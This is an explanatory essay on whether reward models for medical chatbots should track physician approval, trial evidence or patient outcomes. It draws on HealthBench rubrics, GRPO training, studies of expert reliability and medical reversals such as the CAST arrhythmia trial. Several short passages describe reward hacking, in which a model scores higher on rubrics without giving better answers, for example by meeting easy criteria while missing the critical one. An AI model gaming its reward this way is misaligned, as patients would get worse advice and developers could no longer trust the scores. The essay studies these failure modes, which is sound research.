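# Expert consensus or real-world outcomes: what a reward model should be trained to track

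## How do expert judgments become a reward?

A reward model is a program that scores an AI system's answers during training, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A computer can often check answers in mathematics and programming, but it can't check answers to most medical questions, so developers rely on practitioners. Doctors compare answers, rate them, or write down what a good answer should contain, and the reward model applies those judgments to far more answers than any doctor could read. But doctors can agree about whether a treatment works and still be wrong, so developers have to decide whether the scores should track doctors' judgments or patients' outcomes. The same decision comes up in psychotherapy and teaching, where professionals also judge work whose results take time to appear.

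Suppose a 50-year-old woman has a painful knee, and a scan shows a worn, frayed tear in the meniscus, a pad of cartilage that cushions the joint. She remembers no injury, the knee does not lock, and exercises have not helped enough. She asks a chatbot whether a surgeon should trim the torn part. According to Harvard Health's *Surgery for a torn meniscus appears to offer no benefit*, surgeons often perform this operation when nonsurgical treatment does not help enough. A 2013 trial protocol, *Arthroscopic partial meniscectomy in middle-aged patients with mild or no knee osteoarthritis*, called it "the current treatment of choice" but noted that nobody had formally tested it against placebo surgery.

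Finnish researchers have since done so in the FIDELITY trial, which randomly assigned 146 adults with meniscus tears caused by wear to either the operation or a sham procedure in which the surgeon looked inside the knee but left the meniscus alone. Harvard Health reports that the two groups did not differ significantly in function, quality of life or pain after exercise over five years. The ten-year results came out in April 2026 and again showed no benefit from surgery, according to HealthDay's *Partial meniscectomy for degenerative tear shows no benefit at 10 years* (2026). They covered 64 of the 70 surgical patients and 69 of the 76 sham patients. BASK, the professional association of British knee surgeons, warned against reading too much into this. Its *Summary Statement to Guardian Article* (2026) points out that the trial excluded injuries and truly locked knees, the cases in which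 surgery most clearly helps.

Whoever trains the chatbot has to score its possible replies to this woman. One reply recommends the operation, and another tells her that it did no better than a sham operation in a trial of people like her. Surgeons who favour operating would give the first reply a higher score, while scores based on the trial would favour the second. The trainer could also wait a year, ask how her knee feels, and score the reply on that, but the result would be hard to interpret even though this method seems the most direct.

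### Scores from comparisons

The older way to build a reward model starts from pairs of answers. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *ConRub-Med*, trace it to research on learning from human preferences in 2017 and to OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022. A rater sees one question with two answers and picks the better answer. From a large collection of such picks, the developer fits a language model that reads a question and a single answer and returns a number, r. The usual link between the numbers and the picks is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

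P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The predicted split among raters depends only on the gap between the two scores. Equal scores imply an even split, a lead of 1 implies that 73% prefer the higher-scoring answer, and a lead of 2 implies 88%. The developer fits the model by adjusting its parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which in practice means minimising −log P(chosen preferred to rejected), averaged over all the pairs.

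The formula also works in reverse, giving the gap from observed preferences. If nine surgeons in ten prefer the reply that recommends the knee operation, the best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of 0.9/0.1, about 2.2. The gap would be the same whether or not the nine were right, because the data contain only the surgeons' preferences and no patient outcomes.

Experts can also rate items one at a time. In *MedGUIDE*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) asked six experts to rate 500 multiple-choice questions about cancer care from 1 to 5 on each of five clinical criteria. They then trained a small language model on those ratings and used it to rate the other 15,500 questions. They did this to filter out poor questions for a benchmark rather than to train a medical system, but reward models are attractive because they save expert time in the same way.

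### Scores from written criteria

A rubric records the reasons that a single number leaves out. Experts write them in advance as a list of weighted criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) set out an early version for questions with no single correct answer. A language model decides, yes or no, whether an answer meets each criterion, and a formula combines the verdicts. *Rubrics as Rewards* also tested giving the model the whole list and asking for one overall score.

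The main medical example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025. It contains 5,000 health conversations, each ending with a message for an AI system to answer. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that some conversations were generated synthetically and others came from people trying to trip up AI models. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians who between them had practised in 60 countries. The rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, nearly ten per conversation, with weights from −10 to +10 and negative weights for faults.

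The documentation for a public version of the test, Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, gives the example of a woman with type 2 diabetes who fears both needles and low blood sugar. An answer earns 7 points for safety monitoring instructions and 6 for addressing the fear of needles, and loses 8 for inventing clinical information. Across HealthBench, 39% of the criteria concern completeness and 33% accuracy. The rest cover awareness of context, communication and following instructions. So most of the criteria measure something other than whether a medical claim is true. Even for accuracy, *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) includes consistency with current clinical knowledge in its definition.

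Most criteria are specific to a single conversation each. Another 34, called consensus criteria, describe important behaviours that physicians strongly agreed on, though physicians still differ over whether particular answers meet them. At least one of the 34 applies in 3,671 of the conversations.

The score for one answer is

score = (points for all criteria met, including negative ones) / (total positive points available), clipped to between 0 and 1.

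Suppose a rubric gives +10 for telling the patient to seek emergency care, +5 for asking what medicines she takes, and −8 for stating a wrong dose. An answer that sends her to the emergency room but gets the dose wrong scores (10 − 8) / (10 + 5) = 2/15, or 0.13. With the correct dose, it would have scored 10/15, or 0.67. An answer that asks about her medicines, gets the dose wrong and never mentions emergency care scores −3/15, which is clipped to 0.

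Implementations differ on when to clip negative scores to zero. Ravichandran and colleagues clip the score of every answer, whereas Inspect Evals lets single answers score below zero and clips only the average. Clipping every answer raises a weak model's average, because its worst answers count as zero instead of negative. It also gives a poor answer and a dangerous one the same score, zero.

When the scores for separate criteria are added together, an answer that misses the critical point can recover the lost reward by meeting several easy criteria, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) notes. A physician might fail that answer outright for the omission.

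### From a score to a changed model

Reinforcement learning uses the scores to change the system's behaviour. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (Lan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that many of the medical systems use. The system writes several answers to the same question, and the reward model scores each one. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. It then adjusts the system's parameters so that the words in above-average answers become more probable and the words in below-average answers become less probable. Limits on the size of each step and a penalty for drifting far from the starting model keep the changes gradual.

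With the rubric above, four answers might score 0.13, 0.67, 0.67 and 1. Their average is 0.62, so the algorithm strongly discourages the answer with the wrong dose, strongly encourages the complete one and has little effect on the other two. Over thousands of questions, the system gradually learns to produce the kind of answer that scores well on the criteria.

Since only relative standing counts, some differences between scoring formulas disappear in training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a formula that also gives credit for every fault avoided and divides by the total of all weights, positive and negative. The answer with the wrong dose then scores 10/23, or 0.43, instead of 0.13. But for any one question, this score is just the unclipped HealthBench score shifted and rescaled, and GRPO removes both changes. The two formulas train a system differently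 only where clipping has set several bad answers to zero.

Ties are a problem for the method because a group of answers with identical checklist scores gives the algorithm no direction. Zhu and colleagues have a second judge compare the tied answers in pairs, in both orders, and they count a verdict only if it is the same in both.

### HealthBench as a test and as a reward

OpenAI built HealthBench as a test, which measures a model without changing it. One mistaken criterion makes the reported score slightly off, but if the same criterion is part of a reward, training pushes the model toward the mistake each time the question comes up. The model may also learn to score higher without giving better answers, which researchers call reward hacking.

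In April 2026 OpenAI added a harder test, HealthBench Professional, with 525 cases in which clinicians ask for help with consultations, documentation or medical research. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, about a third of the cases came from doctors who were deliberately looking for weaknesses in the models. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, running in a product for clinicians, scored 59.0 out of 100, while physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. The Decoder points out that OpenAI wrote the test and ran its own models on it. Still, doctors fell well short of full marks on criteria that other doctors wrote, so a rubric evidently covers more than, or something different from, what a careful doctor puts in a reply.

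The newer HealthBench Professional has begun to replace HealthBench. When *InclusionMed* (2026) assembled a set of medical benchmarks in November, it dropped HealthBench because it no longer separated models well, and kept HealthBench Professional, with a score that adjusts for answer length.

Researchers still use HealthBench as a reward. Lan and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen3 models on 4,000 of its conversations and tested them on the other 1,000. *MetaRubric* (2026) trains on the physicians' own criteria and point values, and holds back the 1,000 conversations in HealthBench's Hard subset for testing. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025) trained a Qwen3 model by having it grade its own answers to the easier conversations, and the model then beat OpenAI's o3 on the Hard ones. Separating the questions guards against memorised answers, but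 physicians' criteria still supply both the reward and the test, so the test adds no new kind of evidence. A gain shows that the system has learned to satisfy such criteria on questions it had not seen.

Other developers write fresh criteria:

- *ClinAlign* (2026) had physicians edit machine-written rubrics for 7,034 questions. Training on the edited versions worked better than training on the drafts, as measured by HealthBench.
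- Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), at Google Research, built a tree of more than 100 yes-or-no criteria with a panel under a lead physician, and used it as a reward for Qwen models.
- Zhu and colleagues left physicians out of the writing because their time is expensive. Three language models propose criteria, and only those that all three support survive. Consensus among models replaces consensus among doctors.
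- Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026), in *ResidencyRL*, trained a version of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash on whole consultations with simulated patients. The rubric covers diagnosis, management and communication, among other things, with penalties for safety failures.

In a blinded comparison on 97 cases, clinicians preferred the ResidencyRL system to the untrained one 87.6% of the time. Liévin and colleagues say that only research with real patients can show whether these gains improve patients' health.

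OpenAI has described its own practice in more general terms. In January, OpenAI (2026) wrote that physicians' feedback on more than 600,000 outputs had "directly informed model training", but did not say how. By June the count had passed 700,000, and OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) explained that the feedback becomes rubrics that researchers use to measure the company's models.

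### Three targets for a score

All of these rewards are meant to track **expert approval**, meaning whether qualified practitioners would endorse the answer. Experts can judge an answer immediately, and they can assess qualities that few trials address, such as whether a reply is clear or kind. For the woman with the worn meniscus, approval depends on which surgeons the developer asks.

A developer could aim instead at **the best evidence**, meaning what the most trustworthy studies support for people like her. Here that is the sham-controlled trial, so the reply that recommends surgery gets the lower reward. Experts are still needed to find the studies, judge them and decide whether she resembles the people in them. Li and colleagues describe clinical guidelines as drawing on both expert consensus and current evidence. Critics of HealthBench object that its criteria rest on physicians' opinions,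 with no grading of the evidence behind them.

The remaining candidate is **what happened to the person**, in this case whether her knee hurt less a year later. All three often favor the same reply, as when someone has a bleed that won't stop and the reply recommends emergency care. But they can disagree about the knee. Surgeons might mark down a reply that advises against the operation, although the trial supports that advice, and the woman might ignore it, have the operation and feel much better.

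Her recovery would still not show that the operation worked. Statisticians write Y(1) for the outcome a person would have with a treatment and Y(0) for the outcome the same person would have without it. The treatment effect is the average difference,

E[Y(1) − Y(0)],

where E stands for the average over a group of people. Suppose her pain falls from 60 to 30 on a 100-point scale in the year after surgery. Then Y(1) is 30. If her pain would have fallen to 30 anyway, the operation did nothing for her, and if it would have stayed at 60, the operation removed 30 points of pain. Her records look identical in both cases. Longer follow-up does not help, because she cannot go back and live the same year without surgery.

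Random assignment solves this problem for groups. Chance decided who in the Finnish trial had the real operation, so the sham group shows roughly what would have happened to the surgical group without it. The difference between the two groups' average outcomes estimates the average effect, E[Y(1) − Y(0)]. It does not give the effect on any one patient, because an average near zero could also arise if surgery helped some patients and harmed others by as much. The estimate also may not apply to patients unlike those in the trial, which was BASK's objection.

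The best evidence is thus an estimate of the difference between two outcomes, and an individual patient's result is only one of them. A developer who rewarded the chatbot for this woman's recovery would also credit its advice with any improvement that would have happened without it.

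## When does agreement among experts show that they are right?

Developers who reward expert approval usually check that the experts agree. Psychologists call judgments reliable when different judges, or the same judge on different days, give the same answer to the same question. Validity means that the answers are correct, or at least track what they are supposed to measure. If nine in ten surgeons recommend a knee operation, their advice is fairly reliable, but it is valid only if the operation works.

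Agreement among experts is better evidence that they are right when they have had a way to discover their mistakes and do not all make the same ones. Agreement alone puts no upper limit on how often they are wrong, since doctors who agree on everything could be right every time or wrong every time. Disagreement does set a lower limit. When two doctors give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong, so if pairs of doctors disagree on 20% of cases, at least 10% of their answers are wrong.

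### Learning from experience

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgment, while his fellow psychologist Gary Klein had studied firefighters and others whose intuitions were good. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting a professional's intuition. The situation must be regular enough to contain cues to what will happen next, and the professional must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with rapid and clear feedback. Confidence is a poor guide, because people also feel sure when they have had no chance to learn the cues.

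Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who met both conditions. The nurses could spot infants developing life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not explain how. By asking them about particular cases, interviewers identified a set of cues. Some had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A rubric contains only what its writers can put into words, so one that these nurses wrote before the interviews would have left out much of what they knew.

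Anaesthetists do much of their work under similar conditions. If a drug lowers a patient's blood pressure too far, the monitor shows the fall within minutes, and the anaesthetist adjusts the treatment and sees whether the pressure recovers. When anaesthetists agree on how to handle a sudden drop, they draw on many such corrections. Their agreement would be weaker evidence about whether one anaesthetic leaves patients with better memory six months later, because they rarely see patients that long afterwards.

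Psychotherapists can see at once whether a remark calms a client or gives offence. But Kahneman and Klein describe the feedback on therapists' long-term judgments as delayed, sparse and ambiguous. A client who stops coming may have recovered, given up or found another therapist. So therapists' agreement is better evidence that a reply is tactful than that it will reduce depression a year later.

In long-term prevention, even an attentive doctor learns little from experience. Suppose a pill lowers the risk of a heart attack over ten years from 10% to 8%. A doctor who prescribes it to 200 patients should expect 16 heart attacks instead of 20. Chance alone typically moves either number up or down by about four, so after a decade of careful records the doctor still could not tell whether the pill works.

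Feedback can also be quick but misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed that certain patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, which spread the disease and made his predictions come true. A knee surgeon may face a milder version of this problem. If people tend to choose surgery when their pain is worst, many may improve afterwards even if the operation does nothing.

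A professional can be an expert in one part of a job and not in another, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. They cite a 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau, who listed occupations in which experienced people performed well and occupations in which they performed badly. The first list included livestock judges and test pilots, the second included stockbrokers and clinical psychologists, and both included physicians and nurses. A physician may therefore judge one criterion in a rubric well and another badly.

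### Adding more experts

A developer who doubts one expert can ask several and average their answers. How much this helps depends on whether their errors differ. Suppose n experts each estimate how many points of pain an operation removes, and

estimate of expert i = truth + b + e_i.

Here b is a bias common to all the experts, such as a general optimism about surgery, and e_i is the rest of expert i's error. Each e_i has variance s², and any two of them have correlation r. The correlation is above zero when experts trained together or read the same flawed studies, which may lead them all too high on one question and too low on another. The variance of their average combines n variances with n(n − 1) covariances:

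variance of the mean = [n s² + n(n − 1) r s²] / n² = s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

With r = 0.3, ten experts reduce the variance to 0.37s², the same as about 2.7 (1/0.37) independent experts would. As the panel grows, the variance approaches 0.3s², so no number of these experts can reduce it further than about 3.3 (1/0.3) independent ones would.

| Correlation between errors | Independent experts that 10 are worth | Independent experts that 100 are worth | Most that any number is worth |
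|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Averaging does not change b. Suppose the knee operation removes no pain, surgeons on average expect it to remove 15 points, and their remaining errors have a standard deviation of 10 and a correlation of 0.3. One surgeon's typical error is then 18 points. The average of ten surgeons is typically off by 16.2 points, and the average of a thousand by 16.0.

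We also couldn't detect the problem by measuring how much the surgeons disagree. The expected variance among their estimates is s²(1 − r), so experts who share more of their errors (a higher r) agree more closely. A shared bias moves every estimate by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the spread at all.

Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, applies to a group voting on a yes-or-no question. If each member has the same chance of being right, that chance is above one half, and the members err independently, then the majority is more likely to be right than any single member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. For example, if each member is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 is right 75% of the time and a majority of 101 is right 98% of the time. But if all 101 take their answer from the same textbook, they all give the same answer, and the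 majority is right only 60% of the time. And if each member is right only 40% of the time, as might happen with a treatment that most doctors wrongly accept, an independent majority of 101 is right only 2% of the time.

### Checking experts against results

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared how well simple statistical formulas and human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, predicted outcomes such as academic success and violence. The formulas used only part of the information the clinicians had, yet they were more accurate in almost every study. A larger analysis by Grove and colleagues in 2000 covered 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine. The formulas did better in 63 and the clinicians in 8, with no difference in the other 65. Kahneman and Klein, who summarise both reviews, think the formulas did better mainly because the available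 cues were weak and the formulas used them consistently.

Accuracy also depends on which mistakes a doctor is trying to avoid. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) attributes differences between doctors and diagnostic formulas largely to the thresholds they use. A doctor who is very worried about missing a disease will wrongly suspect it in more healthy people, which may be sensible if the disease is dangerous.

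In 1970, Lewis Goldberg measured how much inconsistency reduces clinicians' accuracy. He asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, and fitted a formula to each clinician's judgments. On new cases, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician whose judgments it was fitted to. A reward model fitted to doctors' ratings could improve on the doctors in the same way, by smoothing out their inconsistency, but it would still learn any mistake they make every time.

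Forecasting whether a treatment will work is closer to what a reward for medical advice requires. Researchers asked 137 oncologists for the probability that each of five ongoing randomised trials in their own specialty would achieve its main goal. They scored the forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. The oncologists averaged 0.29, only a little better than the 0.33 expected from random guesses. They judged the overall success rate well, at 34% against an actual 40%, but could not tell which trials would succeed. Pooling their forecasts improved the score to 0.25 but did not help pick out the successful trials. The sample of trials was small, but this is the pattern to expect when averaging cancels the experts'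 individual errors and leaves the ignorance they share.

Researchers forecasting their own trials did no better than if they had answered 50% every time, which earns a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (Benjamin, Hey and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 740 lead investigators, who scored 0.25 on whether the trial would meet its main goal and 0.52 on whether it would finish on time. Only 16.7% of those approached replied. A short course of practice with feedback does not seem to help. *The impact of feedback training on prediction of cancer clinical trial results* (Doussau, Kane and colleagues) randomly assigned some of 148 cancer experts to such training and found no gain in skill.

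Yet oncologists can predict fairly well how long their own patients will live. In *Disarming the guarded prognosis*, they estimated survival for 102 people with incurable cancer. Half the patients lived at least as long as their oncologist's middle estimate, as they should if the estimates were well calibrated. Predicted and actual survival correlated at 0.60, though estimates for individual patients were imprecise. Kahneman and Klein's conditions suggest why oncologists do better here. In ordinary practice, they often see how long their patients live, but they don't see the treatment effects that trials measure.

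Behavioural scientists have faced a similar test. In a 2021 study, *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science*, Milkman, Gromet and colleagues randomly assigned 61,293 members of an American gym chain to a control group or one of 53 four-week programmes of messages and small rewards. About 45% of the programmes increased weekly visits, by 9% to 27%. According to Inverse's *Habit Forming*, 547 outside observers, including 301 lay people, forecast the effects. Timmerman Report's *Beware of the expert fallacy but don't fall into the cynicism trap* (2022) quotes the main findings that the forecasts had "no robust correlations" with the measured effects and were "9.1 times too optimistic".

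The evidence that the forecasters were too optimistic is stronger than the evidence that they could not rank the programmes. Collins (2022) points out in *Megastudy scepticism* that each forecaster saw only three programmes, so each programme received about 17 forecasts from lay people, 9 from public health academics and 5 from practitioners. The results were also noisy, and even the best programme was statistically distinguishable from fewer than half of the others. The study could therefore have missed a modest ability to rank them. Still, *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) compared the 90 practitioners' forecasts with simple benchmarks, and the practitioners did no better.

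Some forecasters have done better in other behavioural trials. Collins cites work by Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos in which academics overestimated the effects of interventions but practitioners did not. In a later study of 22 messages encouraging vaccination, lay people's forecasts correlated with the results at 0.6, while the scientists who had designed the messages showed no such skill.

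### Why HealthBench's physicians disagree

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians of whether AI systems' answers met HealthBench's 34 consensus criteria. In 22.5% of cases, physicians looking at the same answer and the same criterion gave different verdicts. Physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two physicians giving verdicts at random at that rate would have disagreed 35% of the time (2 × 0.77 × 0.23). The physicians disagreed less often than that, though not by a wide margin. If every case has a correct verdict, one physician in each disagreeing pair must be wrong, so at least roughly 11% of the verdicts are wrong.

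The physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variance in the met and not-met verdicts, so physicians differed little in how harsh or lenient they were overall. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. The criterion explained another 15.8% of the variance. The remaining 81.8% was specific to individual cases, and the topic labels in HealthBench did not reduce it. This 81.8% includes real differences in quality as well as disagreement, because some answers plainly meet a criterion that others fail and the statistical model has no separate term for that.

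Some disagreement came from unclear conversations. A separate group of physicians had marked which conversations had missing context or ambiguous phrasing, and which raised questions that medical knowledge cannot answer. The disagreement rate was 28.0% for conversations with missing context or ambiguous phrasing and 13.2% for those with no uncertainty, so the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high. In a separate comparison, insufficient context alone multiplied the odds by 1.56. These effects are clear on average, but the uncertainty labels explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

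Physicians disagreed in 13.4% of cases where the only uncertainty was medical, almost exactly the rate for questions with no uncertainty. They may have agreed on what to tell patients in such cases, or the criterion may have required only that the answer acknowledge the uncertainty. Either way, a developer could not have used the physicians' level of agreement to tell which medical questions are settled.

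Physicians can also agree on how to grade an answer without writing that answer themselves. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of Chinese medical cases, each with 30 criteria written by physicians. Two groups of physicians graded the same answers, and their agreement averaged 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect. When physicians answered 285 of the cases themselves, their answers met only 34% of the criteria. Doctors may leave out points they don't object to, so the criteria evidently describe what physicians approve of when they see it more than what they would write unprompted.

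Zheng and colleagues also trained a small language model on the physicians' verdicts. Its agreement with the two groups was 0.84 and 0.81, higher than the groups' average agreement with each other. The model can therefore reliably replace a physician grader, but the comparison involved no patient outcomes, so it doesn't show whether the model's verdicts are valid.

### Discarding contested criteria

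To make the reward more consistent, a developer could discard every criterion that physicians disagree about, but this can reverse which answers training favours. In the earlier rubric example, recommending emergency care earned 10 points and asking about medicines earned 5. An answer that only recommends emergency care scores 0.67, and one that only asks about medicines scores 0.33. If physicians disagree about the emergency criterion and the developer drops it, the first answer scores 0 and the second scores 1. Training then favours the second answer, although nobody has decided that the emergency advice was wrong.

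In HealthBench, physicians disagreed most often about whether an answer sought enough context (30.0% of cases) and about emergency referrals (25.8%), and least often about how answers expressed uncertainty (19.2%). A filter based on disagreement would therefore tend to remove important guidance on when to ask for more information and when to send someone to hospital.

The filter would let through mistakes that most of the experts share. If nearly every surgeon on a panel favours knee surgery, a criterion that rewards recommending it would probably survive, whatever the sham-controlled trial found. If half the panel had read the trial and changed their minds, the criterion would be more likely to disappear. The reward would then stop distinguishing between recommending surgery and advising against it, just as the experts were starting to correct themselves.

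The filter is also inaccurate when few physicians grade each case, and 94.1% of the HealthBench cases had exactly two graders. If 90% of all physicians would mark a criterion as met, two chosen at random will disagree 18% of the time, and the developer would discard those cases despite the strong majority. If physicians are evenly divided, two will agree half the time, and the developer would keep those cases.

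Borgohain and Mariathas prefer to keep the full range of physicians' verdicts rather than reduce them to one correct answer. A reward could then give 70% of a criterion's points when seven in ten physicians think an answer meets it. This keeps the dissent in the score, but the reward still tracks the physicians' opinions, including any errors they share. Where physicians disagree because a conversation omits the patient's age or medicines, the developer can add the missing facts and ask them again. If they still disagree, a larger panel will show more precisely how opinion is split, but the developer will need evidence from outside the panel to decide which side is right.

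## How often have trials overturned accepted medical practice?

The operation to trim a worn meniscus is an example of a medical reversal. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) defines a reversal as a practice that randomised trials have found to be no better than an earlier or lesser standard of care. The lesser standard may be a placebo, a simpler treatment or no treatment.

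Medicine also changes through replacement, when a new treatment works better than the standard one. If a new drug prevents more strokes than an old one, the doctors who prescribed the old one were still helping their patients. A reversal shows that doctors could have done less with equal or better results. Either change can make a rubric out of date, but a criterion rewarding a practice that trials later reverse was already wrong when the experts wrote it.

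### Counting reversals

Herrera-Perez and colleagues reviewed 7,036 original articles published in *JAMA* and the *Lancet* from 2003 to 2017 and in the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2011 to 2017. Of these, 3,017 reported randomised trials of a medical practice. The reviewers excluded 1,373 trials of novel practices, meaning those that doctors used only in research, and 1,229 trials of established practices with positive or inconclusive results. That left 415 apparent reversals. They then searched for a systematic review, which gathers all the studies on a question, for each reversal and dropped 19 cases in which the review contradicted the trial, leaving 396.

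Herrera-Perez and colleagues report the 396 reversals as 13% of all the trials. But only a trial of an established practice can find a reversal, so the better comparison is with the 1,644 trials of established practices, which gives 24%. Systematic reviews confirmed 209 of the reversals. For the other 187, reviews were inconclusive or did not exist.

An earlier count by some of the same researchers was higher. For *A decade of reversal* (2013), Vinay Prasad and colleagues read the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2001 to 2010 and found 363 articles that tested an established practice. Of these, 146 (40.2%) reversed the practice, 138 (38.0%) reaffirmed it, and 79 were inconclusive. Qureshi's master's thesis, *Evidence Reversal* (2017), covered the same journal from 2000 to 2016 and classified 54% of 611 trials as reversals.

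Reviews of specialist journals give lower figures. Haslam, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis*, found 64 reversals among 495 trials of established cancer practices. Doctors had been using the practices for a median of nine years. *An Analysis of 5 Years of Randomized Trials in Gastroenterology and Hepatology* counted 52 reversals among 212 trials.

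| Review | Tests of established practices | Reversals | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qureshi | 611 | about 330 | 54% |
| *A decade of reversal* | 363 | 146 | 40% |
| *An Analysis of 5 Years of Randomized Trials in Gastroenterology and Hepatology* | 212 | 52 | 25% |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues | 1,644 | 396 | 24% |
| Haslam and colleagues | 495 | 64 | 13% |

Much of the spread comes from definitions. Qureshi counted every trial as either a reversal or a reaffirmation, with no inconclusive category. If we leave out the 79 inconclusive articles, the share of reversals in *A decade of reversal* rises from 40% to 51%, close to Qureshi's 54%. Qureshi also defined reversal more broadly. In 16% of the reversals in the thesis, the practice turned out better than doctors had believed, and in another 19% it worked, but less well. In the other 65%, which is about 35% of all 611 trials, the practice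 proved ineffective or harmful.

The gap between 40% and 24% seems to come mostly from what the two teams considered established practice. Reversals made up 7% of all original articles in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in the earlier review and 9% in the later one, so the journal was not publishing fewer of them. But Prasad and colleagues classified 27% of the articles on medical practices as tests of established practice, while Herrera-Perez and colleagues classified 54% of their trials that way. When peer reviewers asked whether this was too permissive, Herrera-Perez and colleagues conceded that the practices ranged from "some use to near total use". Some of the 396 reversed practices may therefore never have had a consensus behind them.

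Haslam and colleagues also report that 4% of 1,542 cancer trials overturned accepted practice, and suggest that most cancer practices are supported by evidence. But two-thirds of those trials tested novel practices, so little can be inferred from the 4% about practices already in use.

### Drugs for irregular heartbeats

After a heart attack, some people have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991), in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*, note that these beats are a risk factor for sudden death and that doctors often treated them with drugs. Doctors reasoned that suppressing the beats should save lives. Studies in the 1970s and 1980s tested this but were too small to settle it, according to Wiki Journal Club.

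The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested the idea directly. Doctors first gave patients encainide, flecainide or moricizine and used a portable heart monitor to see whether the extra beats subsided. By March 1989, the beats had subsided in 1,727 of 2,309 patients. Only these patients entered the main trial, where they were randomly assigned to the active drug or a placebo, so everyone on an active drug had already responded as doctors hoped.

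The investigators stopped giving encainide and flecainide early because too many patients were dying. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reports that after an average of 10 months, 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). That is about one extra death for every 21 patients. There were 43 deaths from irregular heartbeats, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, among patients on the drugs and 16 among those on placebo. The trial continued with moricizine, as *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes, but that part also ended early after extra deaths in the first weeks of treatment.

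Ordinary practice would not have revealed the problem. A cardiologist with 20 such patients on the drugs should have expected about 1.7 deaths in 10 months, compared with 0.7 without them, a difference too small to notice. But each time the extra beats disappeared from a patient's monitor, the cardiologist had another reason to trust the drugs. The extra beats were a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for what matters to patients.

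### Hormone therapy after menopause

Doctors began prescribing hormones to women after menopause in the 1940s. In the 1970s researchers linked oestrogen on its own to cancer of the womb lining, so doctors added a second hormone to offset that risk. By the 1990s hormones were among the most commonly prescribed drugs, according to Herrera-Perez and colleagues. Many doctors expected them to prevent heart disease as well, because women who took hormones had fewer heart attacks in large observational studies. But those women tended to be healthier and wealthier to begin with. This kind of difference between groups, called confounding, can make a useless treatment look protective.

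The Women's Health Initiative ran two placebo-controlled trials in American women aged 50 to 79. One gave oestrogen with a progestin to women who still had a womb, and 16,608 women took part. The other gave oestrogen alone to women who had had a hysterectomy, with 10,739 taking part. The investigators stopped the combined-hormone trial in 2002, after an average of 5.2 years, because the harms outweighed the benefits. The yearly rates per 10,000 women were:

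| Outcome | Combined hormones | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack or death from coronary disease | 37 | 30 |
| Stroke | 29 | 21 |
| Invasive breast cancer | 38 | 30 |
| Hip fracture | 10 | 15 |

Oestrogen alone also increased strokes and reduced hip fractures, but it had no clear effect on heart disease and did not increase breast cancer.

The women in these trials were 63 or 64 on average, but women who take hormones for hot flushes usually start around 50. In 2007 Jacques Rossouw and colleagues pooled the two trials and grouped the women by time since menopause. Coronary risk was 24% lower with hormones among women within ten years of menopause and 28% higher among those at least 20 years past it. The trend was statistically significant, but the 24% reduction was not, and grouping the women by age instead gave no significant trend. The results are consistent with the idea that timing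 matters, but they don't establish that early treatment protects the heart.

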